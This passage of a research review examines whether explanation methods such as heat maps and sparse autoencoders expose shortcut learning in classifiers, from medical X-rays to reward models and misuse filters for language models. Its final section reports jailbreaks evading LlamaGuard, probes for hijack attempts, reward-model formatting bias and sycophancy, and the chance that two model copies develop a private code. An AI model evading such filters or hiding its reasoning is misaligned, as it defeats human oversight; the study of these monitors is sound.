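They then calculated R², the share of the variation in this ratio that a given factor explains. Across all three kinds of training, the presence of a watermark in the test picture explained at least 45%. For networks trained with an informative or uninformative watermark, its presence in the test picture explained 61% to 70%, while whether the training watermark was informative explained only 2% to 3%. The watermark's measured importance was highest for networks trained without one, so an examiner would have been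 most suspicious of networks that couldn't have learned to use it.

The formulas partly explain this. Layer-wise relevance propagation multiplies by an input's value, and integrated gradients by its distance from a baseline, often black, so a bright pixel can get a high score partly because its value is large. Clark and colleagues tested this by reversing the colour code so that higher numbers meant darker pixels. The pictures looked the same and the networks were about as accurate as before, but two of the methods gave the watermarked area less importance when the mark was present. Integrated gradients did the same for networks trained with watermarks. The other two methods still highlighted the mark, probably because of its sharp edges. An edge-detection filter, which uses no network, also highlighted it.

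A second experiment gave similar results for a cue that covered the whole picture. The researchers made animal pictures darker and vehicle pictures lighter. The AUC of networks that learned this cue fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when the cue became uninformative. Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in brighter pictures, regardless of how the network was trained.

The study used only one type of network and only the default settings for each method. It also ignored whether a pixel counted for or against a class. An examiner who kept that information might have learned more, for example that the mark consistently raised the score for "dog".

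Responding to an uninformative mark can also help a network classify correctly. If the watermark covers part of a cat, the network may detect the mark and subtract it from the fur. The mark then affects the calculation without serving as a shortcut, and a developer who removed the network's response to it could make the network worse.

### What remains of the horse-tag story

Clark and colleagues apply their result to the copyright tag on horse photographs. Some methods might have highlighted the tag even if the classifier had not learned it, because it was small print with sharp edges. The usual account is that heat maps highlighted the tag because the classifier had learned it.

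The tag's appearance can't be the whole explanation, because Bach and colleagues found that the deep network's heat maps, unlike the other classifier's, didn't highlight the tag. The comparison isn't perfect, since the two classifiers needed different versions of the method.

The cut-and-paste tests by Lapuschkin and colleagues provide much stronger evidence, and they don't depend on heat maps. Pasting the tag onto a sports car made the older classifier detect a horse, so the classifier must have used the tag, even if its heat map would have looked similar had it ignored the tag.

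It is harder to defend the general claim that a model has learned any mark that a heat map highlights. If heat maps highlight a mark about as strongly whether or not a model uses it, seeing it highlighted should barely change an examiner's opinion of whether the model does. The garbage-truck watermark that Anders and colleagues found is an example. A heat map can still draw attention to something odd in the data, which the examiner can then test.

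Heat maps can also falsely reassure reviewers that a classifier is working. Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, compared 1,528 heat maps with boxes radiologists had drawn around abnormalities. When a classifier gave the wrong diagnosis, its map still tended to highlight a real abnormality more than expected by chance. In 51.4% of the cases one network missed, they judged that its map had covered the abnormality.

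They also applied an older check that scrambles a network's weights and compares the heat maps before and after. If the maps stay similar, they depend little on what the network has learned. One of the three networks narrowly failed, with a correlation of 0.512.

Small cues are also hard for heat maps to locate. In *Solving the 'black box'*, Ridley reports a comparison of how well seven heat-map methods and radiologists located ten chest X-ray findings. The best method was clearly worse than the radiologists, especially when the finding was small or had a complex shape.

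### Recognising race from X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. Radiologists generally assume this is almost impossible from an X-ray, but the networks had AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on several types of X-ray, and their performance held up on chest X-rays from other hospitals.

The researchers then tried to find out how the networks did it, but age, sex, disease and body build did not come close to explaining the result. Body-mass index alone had an AUC of 0.55, disease labels reached at most 0.61, and a model that combined all four factors reached only 0.65.

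Heat maps were no more helpful. They did not consistently highlight any part of the body, and when the researchers covered the highlighted regions, the AUC fell but was still at least 0.67. In most cases, one ninth of the image was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole. The networks could even predict race from images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays.

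*Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) examines networks that recognise which public collection a chest X-ray comes from, and describes some of their heat maps as "more random". The identifying information was nearly everywhere in the images, so its location explained little, as with the network that recognised hospitals in the study by Zech and colleagues.

Gichoya and colleagues showed that networks trained to predict race can detect it, but they did not test whether disease classifiers rely on it. They suspect that disease classifiers do, because earlier studies had found that some perform worse for certain racial groups, though this difference in performance could have other causes.

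The networks may also have recognised something associated with race that nobody measured. A later study of heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, found that networks could predict age and sex across institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not generalise well. The experiments suggest that the networks predicted race through known confounders. This is a reason to keep looking for a confounder in the X-ray result too, though it doesn't overturn that result, which did carry over to other hospitals.

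### Clinicians and biased models

Some regulators hope that explanations will help clinicians catch a classifier's mistakes. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a randomised trial, published in *JAMA* in 2023. According to Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. They decided whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

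Some of the models were biased on purpose. One, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps, and for the biased models these highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. The Hospitalist gives the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, from a baseline of 73%:

| Model | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
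|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heat maps were 2.2 points more accurate than those who didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice that the heat maps highlighted areas that had nothing to do with the diagnosis.

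Two thirds of the participants didn't know that a model could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, much like the people whom Adebayo and colleagues did not warn. The participants were also diagnosing patients rather than looking for faults in a model, and they saw only six cases with a model's prediction. The trial is therefore good evidence against relying on heat maps as a safeguard during patient care, but weaker evidence about what a specialist could learn from studying hundreds of them. It was also an online survey, so busy clinicians on a ward might behave differently.

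Heat maps may add little to a good model's predictions. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's predictions. Adding heat maps brought it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

### Recent tests with planted cues

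Explanations have done better in some newer experiments, mostly with cues that are easy to isolate. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) added coughs to recordings of happy speech and trained a network to recognise emotions. Its AUC for "happy" rose from 0.761 to 0.943. They explained its predictions with a surrogate, much as LIME does, but silenced short pieces of the recording instead of deleting words. The resulting importance scores located the coughs with an AUC of 0.92.

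They believe this would have exposed the problem to someone who didn't know about it. That is plausible, because every happy training recording contained a cough and an examiner would soon have heard one. But in their published example, the network trained on clean recordings also gave the cough some importance. They suggest that the cough really did affect that network's scores, because its training recordings probably contained very few coughs.

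*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) planted a cue, a coloured patch, in pictures of dogs. As the share of patched dogs in the training data grew, the network misclassified more ships that carried the patch. The researchers combined measures of training examples' influence with heat maps. The combination should show which part of a training picture is responsible for an error. They applied it to pictures of ships with the patch, so they still had to know which inputs to make.

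*Hide and Seek* (2026) varied a planted cue across 11 levels, from useless to perfectly predictive. The method it proposes tracked the models' growing reliance on the cue, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two image collections. On one of these collections, a rival concept method's estimates tended to fall as reliance grew, with a correlation of −0.84. An examiner using it could have thought a model was becoming sounder as it became more dependent on the shortcut.

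Some researchers are trying to have software propose the cues, so that people don't need to suspect one beforehand. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, extract the pieces of sound that explain a classifier's decisions. Audio-language models describe each piece in words, and a language model then looks for recurring concepts. A person only has to read the list and decide which concepts are suspicious.

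*UNMASK* (2026) does something similar for text classifiers, then screens each proposed cue with a statistical test. For a cue associated with label k, it compares the rates

r_present = P(model predicts k, given that the cue is present and the true label is not k)

r_absent = the corresponding rate when the cue is absent

If r_present is significantly higher, the cue may be misleading the model, and the method then tests the cue with altered texts. In the invented pneumonia example, r_present would be calculated from healthy patients whose X-rays had a marker. A program can easily screen many possible cues this way, but only if the data include such patients, and the COVID-19 collections might not.

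### When explanation works

Explanation works best when the cue is visible and has a definite location, as with the tag, the coughs and the coloured patch. Background blur and a patient's race don't meet both conditions, so detecting cues like these requires tests that don't depend on location, such as changing the tint of a whole photograph or matching patients by scanner.

The examiner also needs to look at the right inputs. Adebayo and colleagues advise making heat maps of pictures that contain the suspected cue, and making them for the class that the cue predicts. When there is no suspicion to guide the choice, much depends on how common the cue is. If a share q of a class's pictures contain it and the examiner looks at n of them at random, the chance of seeing it at least once is

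1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

About a fifth of the horse photographs had the tag, so an examiner looking at heat maps for ten of them would have an 89% chance of seeing at least one tagged photograph. If a cue appeared in only 1% of pictures, ten maps would give the examiner less than a 10% chance of seeing it, and a 95% chance would require about 300.

Someone who sees a shortcut in an explanation then has to recognise it as a problem, and a prior suspicion helps most at this step. Sourget and colleagues note that even methods designed to detect bias often rely on knowing the bias in advance. But heat maps also led researchers to two shortcuts nobody had suspected, the tag on horse photographs and the padding around aeroplane photographs. Both cues were visible and had a definite location, and the researchers who found them had studied many heat maps and knew how to test what they saw.

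## How often explanation changes a deployment decision

There seems to be no public case of anyone withdrawing, restricting or replacing a classifier because of a shortcut that a post-hoc explanation first revealed. The published cases are too few and too selective to give a rate, so an estimate also has to draw on interviews with practitioners and on cases in which organisations gave up a system.

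### The documented cases

The table shows the answers to the four questions for 29 examinations. It leaves out cues that experimenters planted, networks that researchers trained only to see whether an image reveals a trait such as race, and disputed shortcuts, such as race in COMPAS. Under "Explanation first", "partly" means the explanation and another method both contributed to the finding. Under "Confirmed", it means researchers tested only some of the cues, or compared different inputs instead of altering the cue.

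| Cue and task | In service | Explanation first | Confirmed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Header words, newsgroup posts | No | Yes | Yes | None |
| Copyright tag, horse photographs | No | Yes | Yes | None |
| Padding, aeroplane photographs | No | Yes | Yes | None |
| Watermarks and other cues, ImageNet | No | Yes | Partly | None |
| Logos and people, truck and fish photographs | No | Yes | Yes | None |
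| Fine detail, manufacturing defects | No | Yes | Yes | None |
| Packet headers, VPN traffic | No | Yes | Yes | None |
| Device counter, network attacks | No | Yes | No | None |
| Incomplete binding rules, molecules | No | Yes | Yes | None |
| Wires and annotations, British COVID-19 X-rays | No | Yes | No | None |
| Heart-monitor wires, collapsed lung | No | Yes | No | None |
| Tint, hair and other cues, skin cancer | Two of five | Yes | Partly | None |
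| Side markers and shoulders, COVID-19 X-rays | No | Partly | Yes | None |
| Single words, question answering | No | Partly | Yes | None |
| Unclosed connections, Heartbleed attacks | No | Partly | Yes | None |
| Hospital differences, pneumonia X-rays | No | No | Yes | None |
| Writing on X-rays, PubMedCLIP | No | No | No | None |
| Chest drains, pneumothorax | No | No | Partly | None |
| Scanner and hospital procedure, hip fractures | No | No | Partly | None |
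| Site and equipment, knee X-rays | No | No | No | None |
| Cues outside the lungs, Spanish X-rays | No | No | Partly | None |
| Surgical ink, skin cancer | Yes | No | Yes | None |
| Traffic volume, network attacks | No | No | No | None |
| Buffer sizes, security flaws in code | No | No | No | None |
| Reused templates, authors of code | No | No | Yes | None |
| App store, Android malware | No | No | Yes | None |
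| Background noise, dementia and other speech | No | No | Yes | None |
| Names of groups, hate speech | Yes | No | Partly | None |
| Asthma, risk of death from pneumonia | No | No | No | Rejected before use |

Only three examinations covered deployed models: the two skin-cancer apps, the product that surgical ink misled, and the five commercial hate-speech detectors. Researchers first found the cue through explanation in 12 examinations, and explanation was partly responsible for the discovery in three more. They fully confirmed the cue in seven of those 12 and partly confirmed it in two.

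Some entries, such as the heart-monitor wires, are judgement calls, but no reasonable change to the middle columns would add a decision to the last column.

The only decision in the table, to reject the neural networks for pneumonia patients, was based on readable rules, not a post-hoc explanation.

The skin-cancer audit is the only case here in which an explanation raised the first suspicion about models in service, and it led to no reported change. These cases therefore include no complete example of an explanation raising the first suspicion and the product then being repaired.

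### What zero decisions can show

Zero decisions in 12 cases does not mean that the rate is zero. Suppose that each time an explanation finds a shortcut, there is a chance p that someone changes a deployment decision, and that the cases are independent. The chance of seeing no such decision in n cases is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

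| Cases without a decision | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

With 12 cases, the result would not be very surprising even if the true rate were as high as 22%. Increasing the sample to 20 cases would only lower that bound to 14%.

The calculation also overstates how much the data show, because in 11 of the 12 cases the model was not in service and so could not be withdrawn. Only the skin-cancer audit could have shown a change to a product, and with n = 1 the bound is 95%, which rules out almost nothing.

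These cases are also not a random sample. Researchers publish and retell striking finds but rarely write up an examination that finds only the expected features, so the table exaggerates how often explanation finds something. On the other hand, fixes inside companies can go unrecorded, as when an engineer notices a suspicious feature and simply deletes it, and this makes explanation look less useful than it is. The bound can't correct for either problem, so it only illustrates how little we can conclude from a small count.

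### What engineers do with explanations

The best evidence about unpublished fixes comes from *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020), which reports interviews with roughly fifty people from about thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools and described what they hoped to gain from them. The other thirty or so, from about twenty organisations, described how their organisations used explanations.

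Engineers and data scientists were the main users of explanations, mostly to check models before release. In five of eight selected examples, the explanations went to engineers instead of loan officers, risk analysts or content moderators. Fixes are easiest before release, because the engineer has the training data and no customer depends on the model yet.

One company's experience comes close to a documented case of an explanation changing a deployment decision. The company was building software to read drivers' facial expressions from video, and its engineers used heat maps to check which parts of the face the models relied on. A detector for raised cheeks relied mainly on the mouth, because people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile. The company partly avoided such problems by training separate detectors for signs like yawning and closed eyes, then combining them in a simple model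 to detect drowsiness. Bhatt and colleagues don't say whether the heat maps prompted this design or whether the faulty cheek detector ever reached a customer.

The same company could not extend the method to its whole collection. Engineers could study the heat maps for one video, but not for 100 million frames, and they learned little from averaging the maps. They considered grouping the maps, much as SpRAy does, but people would still have had to label the groups.

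Some financial institutions made explanation a formal step before release. A company that served them produced Shapley values, the scores behind SHAP, which risk analysts reviewed before launch to check whether the model used the features a person would use. Such a review could stop a release, but the interviews include no count of models that analysts rejected. One research scientist said that senior managers strongly promoted explainability, and in some organisations it became a formality.

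The sample probably overstates how widely companies use explanation, because most organisations in the second group belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice. The study is still good evidence that fixes happen before release, where outsiders can't see them, but it doesn't show how common they are.

### Engineers can approve a faulty model anyway

An engineer who has an explanation may not use it well. Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested this in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), using a model that predicted from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They had put common faults into the data. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, so predicted income jumped at that age.

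The researchers watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company work with the model. Some used SHAP, and the others used a readable model of the same kind as the later pneumonia model. Participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the six issues they were being tested on. Only four noticed the problem with age. One participant saw the jump at 38, admitted not knowing the reason, and still concluded that it made sense.

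The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience and asked whether the model was ready for deployment. About two-thirds rated it favourably, 14.2% were neutral and 18.3% gave it a low rating. For some participants, the researchers had scrambled the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but their deployment ratings did not differ significantly from those of the other participants.

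People in the survey felt less sure of the model but recommended it anyway, which is a worse result for explanation than if they had failed to notice a fault. Similarly, in the laboratory study, heat maps only moved people's ratings of a flawed dog-breed classifier to the middle of the scale. However, nobody in the survey was responsible for a real release. More experienced participants also gave lower deployment ratings, so a company's specialist reviewers might do better than the average respondent.

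### Newer studies of practitioners

Studies from 2024 to 2026 suggest that debugging is still a major use of explanations. In *Industry Practitioners Perspectives on AI Model Quality* (2024), developers described picking out bad results, such as clearly irrelevant search results, and then using explanations to find the cause. The work on the COVID-19 replicas followed the same order. Because this process starts with a visible error, it would miss a shortcut that doesn't produce one.

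For *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* (2024), Habiba, Habib and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners at 11 companies, nine of them German. Three described explanation as a possible debugging tool for developers. Seven complained about the lack of standard approaches, and several had no standard practice of their own. Without one, whether anyone checks a model for shortcuts depends on who is working on it.

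A more pessimistic view comes from Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, who argue that explanations rarely influence real workflows and that people often produce and then discard them. Their own survey of 34 users gives a more mixed picture:

| Answer | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Used explanation for debugging or improving a model | 52.9% |
| Said that it helped significantly with their goals | 44.1% |
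| Said that it helped moderately | 32.4% |
| Did not know how to check an explanation's quality | 44.1% |
| Had trouble fitting explanation into their work | 38.2% |
| Did not evaluate whether the explanation was correct | 23.5% |

More than three-quarters of the survey's respondents found explanation at least moderately helpful. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that explanations rarely matter, unless much of the help was better understanding that never led to a change. The survey had no question about deployment decisions, so its results can't show whether that was the case. About 71% of respondents were academics, and people who had found explanation useful may have been more willing to take part.

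Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify the claims in 617 papers on explanation. About 76% claimed to demonstrate some practical benefit, such as debugging a model or finding a spurious correlation, but only 11% included a study with users. The literature therefore has much less evidence that explanation has helped people than that it could.

Explanation is now common in some industries, so even a low success rate could produce many hidden fixes. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey of 118 firms that the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK regulator. Three-quarters already used AI, and 81% of these, or about 72 firms, used some method of explanation. If one in ten of those 72 firms changed a single model each year because of an explanation, the survey's respondents alone would make about seven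 changes a year, perhaps with no public record of any. The report does not include a count of such changes.

### Explanations in approved medical devices

Medical products have a better public record than bank models, but that record contains little about explanation. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that the FDA had authorised 1,430 AI devices by December 2025, 76% of them in radiology.

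Of 104 products for interpreting medical images that the FDA cleared between January 2016 and October 2023, 59% were triage tools, which move suspicious scans up a doctor's queue without marking where the problem is. Products that offered some explanation usually marked a location. Five described findings in words, five gave measurements, one displayed similar reference cases, and none offered counterfactual images.

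These figures cover only what the doctor sees. A box around a possible tumour helps the doctor check one scan, which is different from searching thousands of scans for shortcuts. Developers of either triage tools or tools with boxes may have studied many heat maps or none before applying for clearance.

There is equally little research on clinical use. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies of AI for scans at the bedside and in similar settings. Fifteen never mentioned explanation, three used it only during development, and two showed explanations to clinical users. None measured whether explanations influenced a clinical decision or a hospital's decision to keep using the software.

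### What did get systems withdrawn

Governments have stopped using many automated systems, and the reasons are often public. Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, found 61 systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned. Half (31) were already in use. The researchers recorded every factor that seemed to influence each decision, so one system can appear in several rows:

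| Factor | Systems |
|---|---|
| Agency's concerns about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Company stopped offering the system | 3 |
| Other | 5 |

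Model explanation is not on the list. It may still have played a part in some of the 61 decisions, because the categories mostly record who objected or what worried them, not how anyone discovered the fault. For example, an agency might have begun to doubt a system's effectiveness after an engineer looked at feature scores. The list also includes 18 bans or moratoriums on systems that authorities may never have used, and many of the other systems were not classifiers of the kind in the table of cases. Still, if explanation had often been decisive, it would probably appear more often in the accounts.

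*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines how critics gathered evidence in 40 campaigns against algorithms, 24 of which ended with an owner or authority abandoning the system in at least one place. Critics either tested the system's outputs or investigated the human decisions behind it. The Gender Shades audit, for example, measured how accurately commercial facial-recognition products worked for people of different races and genders. It needed only photographs, correct labels and the products' answers. Many organisations cited the audit when they later suspended sales or use of the technology.

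Publicity could matter as much as the evidence. Two weeks after an Associated Press story, Oregon's Department of Human Services decided to stop using a tool for screening child-welfare calls that it had been piloting for four years. Court cases were slower and more expensive. In Idaho, an algorithm had cut people's care budgets, and their lawyers spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time before they won a settlement.

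Few owners explained publicly why they had given up a system, and Johnson and colleagues think there were probably other reasons that never became public. They also chose the 40 campaigns partly because enough information was available, so 24 out of 40 is not a success rate for criticism in general. The study is more useful for showing that outsiders often couldn't submit test cases to a system and sometimes didn't even know what information it used. They would have had even more trouble obtaining the model itself, which many explanation methods require.

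### The health-risk and sepsis models

In two cases from American hospitals, outsiders found serious faults in products already in wide use. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial program that helped choose patients for extra care. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score.

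The program predicted the cost of a patient's care, and the health system spent less on Black patients with the same needs. The fault was therefore in the target the developers had chosen, however well the program predicted it. A heat map or list of influential features would probably have shown past costs and diagnoses, which look reasonable in a model of health spending. The researchers found the problem by comparing the scores with a different measure of health. They worked with the manufacturer on an experimental version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, and the disparity fell sharply.

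The second product, made by the health-records company Epic, warned hospital staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), by Wong, Otles and colleagues, tested it on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model's AUC was 0.63, and it missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. According to Johnson and colleagues, Epic overhauled the model, which several hundred hospitals were using, after independent investigations revealed its flaws. The new version had different inputs and a different target, and Epic recommended training it on each hospital's own data.

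The table of shortcuts includes no deployment decision of this kind, and this one followed ordinary measurements of performance. Such measurements also give an organisation a clearer reason to act. A hospital can weigh missing two-thirds of sepsis cases against the cost of replacing the software. An altered image with less hair in it is much harder to act on, unless someone also counts the melanomas that the classifier misses as a result.

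### Two estimates

A single rate would be misleading because it would combine very different events, such as engineers fixing a model before release and an owner withdrawing a product from service. Each estimate below is a share of the models that someone has examined with a post-hoc explanation. The estimates are judgements based on weak evidence, and their ranges are not statistical confidence intervals.

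| Result of the examination | Range | Best guess | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone changes the model or its data before release | 2–25% | About 10% | Low |
| The owner withdraws or restricts a model in service | 0–5% | Below 1% | Low for the figure, moderate that it is lower than the rate before release |

The top of the first range comes from the 2026 survey of 34 users. About 53% used explanation for debugging or improvement, and 44% of all users said it had helped significantly. If explanation helped those who were debugging as often as it helped the rest, it significantly helped debugging in about 23% of the projects. This is probably too high for typical companies, given who answered the survey. Significant help also may not have led to a change in the model.

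The deployment survey by Kaur and colleagues is a better guide to the bottom of the range. In it, 18% of respondents gave a low rating to a model with several faults. Nobody seems to have measured how many examined models have faults that serious, but if one in five does and people object to 18% of those, they would object to about 4% of all examined models. A few people in the survey objected only because they wanted more tests, not because of the explanations, so 2% is a reasonable lower end. The best guess of 10% gives some weight to the interviews by Bhatt and colleagues, in which checking models before release was the normal use of explanation.

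The second estimate rests on almost no direct data. The skin-cancer audit is the only relevant examination in the table, and it led to no reported change. The other reasons for a low figure are indirect. Outsiders rarely get the access they need, owners can dispute an explanation more easily than a count of errors, and public accounts of cancelled systems cite other kinds of evidence. A rate of a few per cent remains possible, because a company could withdraw a product after an internal examination and give customers a different reason. If it kept the product on sale and quietly retrained the model, the range for fixes before release would be the better guide.

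Neither estimate should be applied to the most capable language models, because a few AI laboratories examine those models with far more staff and access than an outside auditor usually has. The section "What explanation has found in frontier language models" covers those laboratories' release decisions.

Companies could replace the first estimate with real data with fairly little effort by recording, for each model they examine, what first raised a suspicion, which test confirmed it and whether anyone changed the model as a result. If a company examined 59 models chosen without regard to the outcome and changed none of them because of an explanation, it could conclude with 95% confidence that explanations lead to changes in fewer than 5% of its models.

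## What explanation has found in frontier language models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The leading ones are language models, which write text instead of choosing from a fixed set of classes, but the systems that labs build around them contain classifiers.

A reward model scores answers during training, and developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Given two answers to the same question, a reward model in effect sorts them into better and worse. A misuse filter classifies each request as harmful or harmless. Both can learn shortcuts, and a reward model's shortcut spreads to the language model, which learns to produce whatever scores highly.

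In 2026, researchers used explanation to locate shortcuts in both kinds of classifier, but ordinary tests had already exposed the problem each time. Explaining the language models themselves has produced few findings that were both new and confirmed. The best example of such a finding is a batch of badly translated training data.

### Sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents every word or piece of a word as a list of thousands of numbers, called its activity. A single number rarely has a clear meaning. The usual explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have numbers, so each number takes part in many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a network that splits this activity into a much larger set of features, with only a few active at once. Researchers build and use one as follows:

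1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activity h at one layer.
2. Pass h through an encoder, which computes a strength for every feature and sets most of them to zero. Call the list of strengths f.
3. Pass f through a decoder, which multiplies each feature's fixed direction by its strength and adds up the results. This gives a copy of the activity, ĥ.
4. Adjust the encoder and decoder until the copies are close and few features are active.
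5. Name each feature by looking at the passages that activate it most.
6. Remove or strengthen a feature and check whether the model's output changes as the name suggests.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, give the quantity that step 4 minimises as

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term measures how badly the copy matches the original. The second is the sum of the feature strengths, multiplied by λ. Suppose the activity is (3, 4) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions together rebuild it exactly with strengths 3 and 4, which makes the second term 7λ. The third rebuilds it exactly on its own with strength 5, which makes the second term only 5λ, so training favours the single feature.

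As Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, nothing in this formula rewards features that people can understand. The features are named afterwards, and a name can predict when a feature is active without capturing what it does. A feature named "legal text" might respond to long sentences instead. The name is a hypothesis, like a highlighted patch on a heat map, and the intervention in step 6 tests it.

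### Reward models that prefer formatting

Sun and colleagues studied six open reward models that prefer answers with Markdown, a simple code for bold text, headings and lists. They used a benchmark that pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one. In its easy cases the correct answer has the better formatting, in its normal cases the two have the same formatting, and in its hard cases the incorrect answer has the better formatting. Averaged over the six models, accuracy was:

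| Cases | Before | After removing formatting features |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88.1% | 83.0% |
| Normal | 74.2% | 73.1% |
| Hard | 46.2% | 53.5% |

The original models did worse than chance on the hard cases. That result had already revealed the bias, so the sparse autoencoders only located it.

Sun and colleagues had a language model write 500 answers in Markdown and then strip out the formatting without changing the words. They compared how active each feature was on the two versions, ranked the features by how large and consistent the difference was, and kept the top ten. One of these responded to the asterisks that mark bold text. They then set all ten features to zero whenever the reward model scored an answer.

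They describe the result as eliminating format-based differences, but the table doesn't support that. The gap between easy and hard cases shrank only from about 42 percentage points to about 30. Other differences in style, such as length, might explain the remaining gap. Some of the preference could also lie deeper in the networks. The researchers used autoencoders that others had trained on the underlying language model, and these reproduced the reward models' activity well only in the first ten layers. An examiner who uses an autoencoder trained on the underlying model therefore can't see much of what reward training changed.

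The features allowed a fairly precise repair. When Sun and colleagues instead subtracted the average difference in activity between formatted and plain text, overall accuracy fell from around 70% to between 48% and 60%. But a repair that suits one model may damage another. When they used features from one reward model to repair another, Tulu, its accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% on hard cases but fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on easy ones, lowering its overall average.

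*BiasReducer* (2026) extends this kind of repair to length, confidence and sycophancy (the tendency to flatter or agree with the user). It trains chosen features to represent these attributes, so someone has to specify the attributes in advance. Neither method has been shown to discover a preference that nobody suspected.

### Filters that recognise the dataset

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained filters to detect harmful requests and attempts to hijack a language model. The filters were linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. He collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, merged two that were nearly the same, and tested the filters in two ways. One test used held-out prompts from the datasets in training. The other left out a whole dataset at a time, which makes it an external test. The AUCs were:

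| Language model that supplied the activity | Familiar datasets | Unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5, 4 billion | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5, 2 billion | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Six of the datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless prompts. A filter could therefore score well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from, just as the COVID-19 classifiers could by recognising the source of an X-ray. A separate classifier used sparse-autoencoder features to identify the dataset correctly 96.6% of the time.

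Fomin then looked for the features responsible. For each feature j, he calculated

r_j = min over i of ( w_j without dataset i / w_j )

where w_j is the weight that the filter gives to the feature. A value near 1 means that the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is missing. A low or negative value means that its usefulness depends on one dataset. Fomin called features below 0.5 shortcuts, and 14 of the top 50 features for Llama fell below that line. The count depends a lot on the threshold, and other reasonable choices gave anything from 14% to 56% of the features. Six of the 14 would have passed a simpler check, because they were clearly more active on attacks than on harmless prompts.

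Removing all 14 features lowered the AUC by only 0.1 percentage points because other features compensated, as other cues did in the knee X-ray models. So Fomin doesn't claim that these features caused the gap. The explanation also depended on the external test, because calculating r_j requires retraining the filter without each dataset.

These filters existed only for the study. Fomin also tested LlamaGuard, a filter that Meta publishes for others to use, but examined only its outputs. LlamaGuard caught 97.4% of direct harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. This gap could arise because LlamaGuard relies on a shortcut, or because its developers never designed it to catch jailbreaks.

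### Putting internal activity into words

With a sparse autoencoder, someone still has to interpret a list of features. Two newer methods produce sentences instead. An activation oracle is a language model that people have trained to answer questions about a piece of activity, such as what topic it represents. A natural language autoencoder works without a question, and it checks its descriptions by trying to rebuild the activity from them:

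1. One copy of the language model, the verbaliser, receives the activity h in place of a word and writes a short description.
2. A shortened copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces ĥ.
3. Training adjusts both copies to make ‖h − ĥ‖² small. The verbaliser gets a higher reward when the reconstructor comes closer.

The two copies could in principle develop a private code. To keep the descriptions readable, Anthropic's researchers start the training with summaries written by its model Claude and penalise the verbaliser for drifting from that style. They report the fraction of variance explained,

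1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

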